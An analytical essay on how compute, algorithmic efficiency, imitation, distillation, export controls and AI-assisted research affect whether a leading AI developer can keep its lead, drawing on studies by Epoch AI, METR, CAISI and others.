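So far E has been the same at every scale, but some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

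Researchers took a small modern language model, undid improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. All of them together reduced it by 7.9x, although multiplying the separate results gives 21.7x. Even with an allowance for methods the researchers could not test, the total reduction at small scale was below 100x.

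Most of the missing gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. To reach a loss that was easy to achieve, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. The extrapolated figure at the scale of 2017's notable models is about 77 times.

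The other change was a better balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted after 2022. The efficiency gains, extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, were 352x from the switch to the transformer and 3.7x from the rebalancing. Together they make up 88%, on a log scale, of the 3,360x gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

Such methods favour whoever has more compute. Suppose the gain from a method is proportional to compute raised to a power s. Effective compute then grows as compute to the power 1 + s, and if both developers use the method,

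effective compute ratio = R^(1 + s)

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1x in a run of 10^20 operations and 4x in a run of 10^25. That makes s about 0.11. If the gain doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, s would be 0.30.

| | s = 0 | s = 0.11 | s = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
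| Effective ratio at the start | 2.00 | 2.16 | 2.46 |
| Effective ratio in year five | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Effective ratio in year ten | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| How much faster A's efficiency must improve than B's | 1.33x | 1.38x | 1.45x |

The crossover date does not move, because the ratio of A's compute to B's is 1 at that point, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. A has more compute for the first 2.4 years, so it benefits from these methods. After that they widen B's lead, and A needs a bigger efficiency advantage to compensate.

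*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while a developer has enough compute to exploit them. Once A reached that limit, further algorithmic improvements would not raise its capability until it bought more hardware, so efficiency could not replace compute at all.

Scale-dependent methods also make it harder to separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute. With s = 0.30, a developer whose compute grows 4x a year becomes 1.5 times as efficient each year without any new ideas. An analyst could credit that gain to the algorithm that made it possible or to the hardware that produced it. This may be another reason why Kaplan's division of credit differs so much from the study's.

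It is uncertain how much any of this matters between A and B today. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so any conclusion about frontier scale is an extrapolation. The two big changes are also several years old, so their effect on a current rivalry depends on whether newer methods behave the same way. Mertens and colleagues provide a weak test of this, because their data cover a short period and one benchmark. If newer methods helped large models more, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute should have grown over time, but they found no significant change.

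Davidson argues that the distortion is small if a company compares its current methods with those of a few months ago, since its scale will hardly have changed. A developer comparing itself with a rival has to be more careful, because a method that performs better in A's small experiments may perform worse at the scale of B's next model, or the reverse.

### How fast efficiency improves

A also needs to know how fast B's methods are improving, since its own have to improve 4/3 times as fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. Their method places models on a common scale even when developers tested them on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, a statistical analysis then separates the improvement due to more training compute from the improvement due to better software.

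The sixfold figure is uncertain. It is higher than earlier estimates, though the paper calls it broadly consistent with them. The best-known earlier figure, for training methods between 2012 and 2023, is about 3x a year. The study by Mertens and colleagues would imply about 3.5x if its 7.5x gain had built up evenly, but their regression puts the whole gain before the middle of 2024. The apparent halt after that looks more like noise than a real one.

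At the other end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates catch-up progress of 16x to 60x per year for 2023–2025. It counts gains from later training stages and tracks the least compute that has achieved a given capability at each date. A commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor efficiency, so later models could match them with much less compute and no great advance in methods. The commenter expected that leaving out those models would bring the estimate back near the earlier ones.

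The objection matters because the right rate depends on what we want to predict. The high figure, which includes the gains from a wasteful starting point, may be right for predicting how little compute someone would need to match Grok 3, but the lower ones are more relevant to how fast B's best methods will improve. The next table applies each rate to the running example. The last column assumes that both developers improve at the same rate.

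| Estimate | B's efficiency gain per year | Gain A needs to hold its position | A's lag in year five with equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, 2012–2023 | 3x | 4x | 3.6 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, annualised | 3.5x | 4.7x | 3.4 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 8x | 2.8 months |
| MIRI, low | 16x | 21x | 2.2 months |
| MIRI, high | 60x | 80x | 1.6 months |

The estimates differ by a factor of 20, but A's lag in year five changes by only two months. In every row, A needs a private advantage that makes its yearly efficiency gain a third larger than B's. If progress comes in steps that each raise efficiency by 5%, B needs about 37 steps for a sixfold gain, and A needs about 43 for an eightfold gain. If B's gain is 60-fold, B needs 84 steps and A needs 90. In both cases, A has to find about six improvements a year that B neither discovers nor copies.

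## How quickly followers catch up

Copying by rivals makes A's efficiency advantage hard to keep while it leads, but A can copy B once B has overtaken it. Better hardware and methods also make every capability cheaper, so A eventually reaches whatever B can do today. How much falling behind harms A depends largely on how long that takes.

### Cheaper training helps both sides

Pilz and colleagues treat performance p as a function of the money i that a developer invests in training compute:

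p = f(i)

The function f rises every year as hardware and algorithms improve. A given level of performance therefore costs less, so more developers can afford it (the paper's *access effect*). A given budget also buys better performance, so the largest spender can reach levels nobody has reached before (the *performance effect*).

The cost of training a program to a given level of performance can fall quickly. Training one to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, falling by a factor of almost four each year.

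Suppose costs fall fourfold a year, a leader spends $100 million on each model and a follower spends $10 million. A capability that would cost $400 million today comes within the leader's budget after one year. The follower has to wait until the cost reaches $10 million, which takes 2.7 years. Its lag is

ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.7 years

or about 20 months. The lag is the same for every later capability, because it depends only on the ratio of the budgets and the speed at which costs fall. If a capability makes a new kind of product possible, the leader can sell that product for 20 months without competition from this follower.

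A performance ceiling helps the follower catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains hardly matter. If the $400 million capability is also as good as its task requires, the leader has nothing left to gain after year one, and the follower catches up 20 months later. The leader may still keep its customers because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, it can use its head start to build its models into products that people find hard to leave.

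Rising investment helps the leader. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023, with spending growing nearly 3x a year. The next table shows what happens if the leader in the example multiplies its budget by 2.5 each year while the follower's stays at $10 million.

| Cost of the capability today | Leader reaches it, constant budget | Leader reaches it, growing budget | Follower reaches it | Lag, constant budget | Lag, growing budget |
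|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | year 1.0 | year 0.6 | year 2.7 | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |
| $4 billion | year 2.7 | year 1.6 | year 4.3 | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| $40 billion | year 4.3 | year 2.6 | year 6.0 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

The follower reaches each capability on the same date in both cases. The lag grows only because the leader gets there sooner.

The example assumes that better methods reach everyone at once, which is less true than it used to be. OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. The example also assumes that developers can use only models they have trained themselves, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. By the formula above, a developer training its own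 models would need a quarter of the leader's training budget to stay one year behind. Hobbyists have far less money than that, but they keep up because someone else has paid for the training.

### Inventing, copying and learning from a rival's model

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of its leading rivals' compute can compete at the frontier. Such a developer could invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods or train on the outputs of their models. Each approach closes the gap only if it helps this developer more than it helps its rivals.

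Invention is the only one of the three that can take a follower past the leader. A developer that is short of compute has a strong reason to find ways to save it, and it risks less compute on each experiment because its training runs are smaller. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, invented an influential way to reduce the memory a model needs and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. But testing ideas also takes compute, and richer developers can pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore expects developers with more compute to innovate faster, if anything. The disadvantage is much smaller for A, which still has almost half of B's compute in year five.

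Followers can skip much of the work of discovery by copying what the leader did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

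Even a follower that copies perfectly needs time to train its model, perhaps three months, and the leader keeps improving during that time. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Copying has not saved followers most of their research costs, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

Training on a stronger model's outputs, or *distillation*, favours the follower more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The follower collects many answers from the leader's model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek used answers from R1 to train smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much initial training compute to match the distilled models' scores on one set of science questions, and at least hundreds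 of times as much to match their scores on a set of mathematics problems.

Such large differences between tests suggest that neither figure is a good guide to general ability. Epoch AI thinks a several-fold saving is plausible across broader sets of tests. The data are not hard to get in bulk. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Anthropic's Claude.

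A student model loses much of its teacher's ability if it is too small. R1 scored 80% on a mathematics competition, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 73% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 29%. Students also tend to do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind, and a follower still seems to need its own reinforcement learning to produce a model that reasons across many kinds of task. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

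Imitation can bring A close to B but not past it, because there are no outputs to learn from beyond the level of B's model. A also has to wait for B to release that model before it can start. The several-fold saving from imitation therefore applies only up to that level, and multiplying R by it would give the wrong answer, even though A needs to be only 2.1 times as efficient as B in year five.

If A then needs three months for training, imitation helps it little in year five, when it is only 2.8 months behind anyway. By year ten, A would be 8.2 months behind without imitation. Imitation could cut that to about three months, plus however long B used the model privately before releasing it. With a smaller lag, a follower also needs a smaller invention of its own to get ahead.

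### Open-weight models are four to eight months behind

Open-weight models provide the best evidence on real followers, because outsiders can test them and most of their developers have less compute than the frontier companies. Epoch AI measured their lag from January to May 2026 using its capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with.

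The gap on the index averaged eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of seven points for January 2023 to October 2025. The true gap is probably somewhat wider, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and companies with closed models do not always release their best.

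CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a longer lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks, some of them private, and gave each model a single ability score based on which tasks it solved and how hard they were. DeepSeek's model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, it performed like models that were two months old, so about six months of the lag depended on the choice of tests. The article *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones.

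The UK's AI Security Institute published its first comparison of open-weight and frontier models' cybersecurity performance in July 2026. It found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

| Measurement | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
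| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | January – May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, five fields | April 2026 | 8 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | 7 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 |

It is hard to say whether the lag is growing. The later figures are higher than the early ones, but most come from different tests, and the one series that tracks cybersecurity shows the lag shrinking.

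A developer can be only a few months behind and still trail by a large margin in performance. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

British and American government testers found an even wider gap when they examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. However, it completed the whole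 attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests.

### Chinese developers and the supply of chips

Chinese developers are the clearest example of rivals whose compute growth is restricted. The United States has required licences to ship Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022. Since then, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

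Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers supplied China with 660,000 H100 equivalents of compute through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead uses demand to estimate the total, at about 2.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together used 6.1 million at the end of 2025.

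Chinese factories cannot yet make up the difference. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

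American export controls explain only part of China's compute gap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers are short of capital as well as chips. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Beijing has also restricted supply. The United States had allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips on condition that they stayed in China, but AI Central reports that Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations, and by April Nvidia had earned nothing from the sales.

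Chinese developers have stayed surprisingly close to the frontier given how little compute they have. If effective compute at the frontier grows 24x a year, like B's in the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of the compute and equal methods would be 8.7 months behind. Most of the measured lags are shorter. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. Algorithmic progress of 6x a year would account for a factor of 2.3 over that time. The remaining factor of about five would have to come from Moonshot's own methods, imitation or errors in the compute estimates. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

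### Two new restrictions in late 2026

Chinese developers could get around the export controls by renting chips abroad, which American rules mostly allowed. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centers that provide Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot, which prefers to rent overseas, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

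That delay would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model launched as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add three months to the lag.

American developers are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that new safeguards against it had slowed Moonshot and helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. One of the people familiar with the companies said Moonshot had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use, so safeguards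 at two companies may mostly shift distillation to other developers' models.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan said that restricting access to rivals' outputs slows the updates between flagship models, because those updates depend on later training. Chan also said that restricting compute slows the large initial training runs behind the flagships.

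### Whether export controls preserve a lead or only delay rivals

Supporters of export controls point first to chip supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its talent, electricity and data cannot make up for it.

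Export controls may also lengthen the lag. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors, partly because of these controls.

Sceptics of export controls argue that China will catch up anyway. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which favours controls, concedes that they can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at 3% by October 2026, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. It measured the gap on LiveBench, a broad test scored out of 100. Controls may also strengthen China in the long run by pushing its developers towards domestic chips.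 USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress, says that restricting chips for frontier training does little to slow the use of AI in Chinese industry.

The two sides mostly rely on different kinds of measure. Scores on bounded tests converge even when the lag does not shrink, for the reasons in the earlier proof, so a narrowing gap on LiveBench is weak evidence that controls have failed. In the same month, the best open-weight model, also Chinese, was still six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Even on LiveBench, the Chinese model scored 81.1 and the American one 83.4, so the Chinese model lost 14% more points.

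CAISI's results show the same contrast within a single evaluation. The first four rows of the table are percentages, and the last is the fitted ability score, which has no maximum.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics competition (PUMaC) | 96 | 96 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 96 |
| Translating programs between languages (private) | 44 | 78 |
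| Difficult cybersecurity challenges | 32 | 71 |
| Fitted ability score | 800 | 1260 |

Export controls seem to have had no effect on the mathematics test results. The difference in ability scores means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's.

If the lag stays constant, the leader stays ahead indefinitely, but the follower still gets every capability a few months later. The value of the lead depends on what the leader does in those months. AISI describes the lag in cybersecurity as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Six months may be enough to fix many known flaws, but it would not stop a rival from eventually building the same tools.

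A growing lag would be stronger evidence that export controls preserve a lead. Suppose compute at the frontier grows 4x a year and both sides' algorithms become six times as efficient each year. A Chinese developer whose compute grew only 2x a year would fall another 2.6 months behind every year, and one whose compute didn't grow would fall another 5.2 months behind. The lag Epoch AI measured has grown much more slowly, by about a month between two periods whose midpoints are nearly two years apart. Either Chinese compute had been growing almost as fast as American compute, or imitation made up for its slower growth.

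Both restrictions from late 2026 are too recent to appear in these figures. Operators that already rent chips to Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence. Paul Triolo, an industry consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, while Chinese developers gradually become less dependent on foreign chips.

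## Whether a compute lead compounds through AI research

A leader could stay ahead if its advantage in compute helped it widen its lead. Developers use compute to run experiments that test new ideas, and increasingly to run AI systems that suggest ideas, write code and analyse results. This research produces better algorithms, which get more out of every chip, including the chips used for research. A developer with more compute might therefore improve its algorithms faster than its rivals, and its lead in effective compute would grow beyond its lead in hardware.

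A compute lead can speed up the AI research that would extend it, but new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether the lead compounds depends on which effect is stronger.

### A simple model of the loop

Let C be the compute a developer uses for research and S the efficiency of its algorithms, so that CS is its effective research compute. In a simple model, efficiency improves at the rate

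growth rate of S = δ × (CS)^m × S^(−n)

The growth rate is proportional, so a rate of 0.1 means S is rising by 10% a year. The constant δ sets the overall speed. The exponent m measures the returns to research effort, so doubling CS multiplies the growth rate by 2^m. The exponent n measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so if effort stays the same, each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^n.

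Collecting the powers of S gives

growth rate of S = δ × C^m × S^(m − n)

If n is larger than m, each efficiency gain slows the next, and progress continues at the same pace only if compute keeps growing. If m is larger than n, each gain speeds up the next, even without new chips.

Suppose n is larger and compute grows by a constant factor each year. Efficiency then settles into constant growth too, at the rate where the rise in C^m exactly offsets the fall in S^(m − n):

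log growth of S = m/(n − m) × log growth of C

Log growth is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor, so A's compute has a log growth of ln 3 and B's of ln 4. Adding the growth of C to both sides gives the growth of effective compute:

log growth of CS = n/(n − m) × log growth of C

If m = 0.5 and n = 1 (values invented for illustration), the multiplier is 2, and A's effective compute eventually grows 9x a year while B's grows 16x. This doubles B's advantage in log growth, so the ratio of A's effective compute to B's shrinks by 44% a year instead of 25%.

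The next table applies these values to the running example. Both developers start with equally good algorithms, neither learns from the other, and δ is set so that B's efficiency grows 4x a year.

| Year | Compute ratio R | A's efficiency relative to B's | Effective compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.30 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
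| 4 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The loop helps A at first. Its larger research budget gives it better algorithms, which delay the crossover in effective compute from 2.4 years to 2.9. After that the loop helps B, and by year ten A has 2% of B's effective compute, compared with 11% without the loop. A's time lag still ends up growing by only about 2.5 months a year because the loop speeds up both developers, but each month of lag represents more progress.

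The outcome is very different if m is larger than n. Suppose, again as an illustration, that m = 1 and n = 0.5, and that B's efficiency starts out growing 2.8x a year. A's efficiency then starts out growing 7.8x a year, because A has twice the compute. In the model, A's efficiency becomes infinite after eight months and B's after eleven. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so some limit that the model leaves out would apply first. But B needs 2.4 years to match A's compute, so its faster hardware growth comes too late to matter. B still reaches the same point only three months after A, so A's lead lasts only if A does something in those three months that B cannot undo.

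### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

The best evidence that such a loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August to October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people.

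METR's main measure was Anthropic's own capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

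Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and still direct the work themselves. In informal polls, staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

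The estimated speed-up is also uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4x when they include other companies' models. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, both of which would exaggerate the speed-up. METR may also have underestimated it, since some growth rates have risen again recently.

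Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative so that it wouldn't help other developers, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

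METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), adds that by mid-July, Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The speed-up may instead have come from reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) similarly found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning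 models. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic has had a one-off gain that will not compound. METR allows for other causes in late 2025 but thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. Its reasons are redacted, so the public evidence cannot settle the question.

Even if AI did cause the doubling, m need not exceed n. When AI systems do research, extra compute adds research staff, which raises m. With n = 1, raising m from 0.5 to 0.75 is enough to double the log growth of effective compute, from 2 to 4 times that of hardware. Progress would then be faster but steady, and would still depend on growth in compute. B would benefit most, and A's effective compute would eventually shrink by 68% a year relative to B's. Progress that kept accelerating while compute grew at the same rate as before would be evidence of a runaway loop.

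### Google's report and its chief disagree

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists among its main findings that AI has not significantly accelerated Google DeepMind's AI research from end to end. AI has automated some parts of the work, but people remain involved.

The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) that AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. Staff delegated 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, and people still had to correct the other 88%. People also choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training runs fail. The assessment drew on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

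DeepMind also tracks an index built from 92 tests, which rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase in pace matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, but it was not statistically significant, so Google's data fit a modest acceleration about as well as none. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and compute.

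Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He also credited it with the recent leap in the Gemini models' capabilities (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). The October report and the interview may both be accurate, since Google had released more models by then and AI can do a lot of the work without making the whole process faster. But the October report is better evidence, at least for the period up to September, because the interview included no measurements and a company competing for customers has reason to sound as if it is speeding up.

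### OpenAI's losses and two years of stored-up research

The sharpest change is in OpenAI's data, where the loss of its models has fallen seven times as fast since early 2026 as before. OpenAI disclosed the losses of 13 models. Cotra and Denain left one internal model out of their calculation and placed the start of the faster decline in February. OpenAI attributes only a smaller part of the change to automation, although it says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

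The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation that needs no loop. For two years, OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had saved up, and then used compute it already had for several larger runs. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the baseline that other explanations must improve on. It also fits OpenAI's own attribution better than an explanation based on automation.

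Lower loss may not translate fully into greater ability, either. Two broad capability indexes show no similar break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional tokens when they answer. A model with a much lower loss might therefore gain less than expected from working longer on a problem.

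Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the larger effect is still to come. He writes that as soon as 2027, research on training methods could conceivably have a sudden run of results like the one in mathematics. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all report that AI contributes to their research, but only the study of Anthropic finds that AI is the main cause of faster progress.

### Whether experiments hold the loop back

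AI systems that think faster still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the Anthropic study, calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to make up the whole difference. With the rates used earlier, 4x a year for compute and 6x for algorithms, doubling total log growth requires algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast:

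(2 × ln 24 − ln 4) / ln 6 = 2.8

Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

With no extra compute, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for the current requirement is about 10x. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, 12x, but both numbers are so uncertain that the match only weakly supports the estimate.

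In this formula, compute already partly limits research, since ten times the labour makes it only 3.2 times as fast. The limit may be stricter in reality. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, five for designing an experiment and five for running it. Making the design work ten times as fast shortens the cycle to 5.5 days, a speed-up of 1.8x. Even instant design would at most double the pace without more compute or smaller experiments.

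Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as tied to research compute, which supports a stricter limit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues find that the most valuable methods help most at large scale. Small experiments can miss such methods, so this finding also supports a stricter limit.

METR, by contrast, saw no significant evidence that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would halt Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months. Its researchers changed their minds about such bottlenecks several times and are not confident. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Pachocki concedes that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. An AI that found such insights by reasoning would need fewer experiments.

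If AI has made Anthropic's algorithms improve 2.8 times as fast, the strict limit of 2x in the ten-day example can't be right for Anthropic. But METR's published finding rules out only faster growth in *training* compute as the cause. Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing about 4.3x in 2026, compared with 2.7x in 2025, and some of the increase may have paid for more experiments. Naam, a sceptic, adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse in real work than on tests. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. Compute therefore probably limits the loop, but not tightly enough to have prevented the acceleration so far.

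A tight compute limit slows the loop for everyone, but it also makes A's hardware gap with B matter more. With equally good researchers in year five, A would make discoveries at 69% of B's pace if labour and compute mattered equally, and at 47% if only compute mattered. A would have a better chance to compete through better AI researchers if the limit were loose. Anthropic, for example, has sped up with less compute than OpenAI and, on nostalgebraist's reading of the public scores, has taken the lead.

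### Leaks and shared tools limit the advantage

The compounding in the table depends on B keeping its algorithms secret. Suppose instead that A copies every improvement three months after B makes it. If B's algorithmic efficiency grows 4x a year, it grows 1.4x in three months, so A's algorithms are always at least 71% as efficient as B's. Copying makes no difference in year five, when A's own algorithms would be about as good as the copied ones, but by year ten it would give A 8% of B's effective compute instead of 2%. A faster loop makes secrecy more valuable. If B's efficiency grew 100x a year, a three-month lead would be a factor of 3.2.

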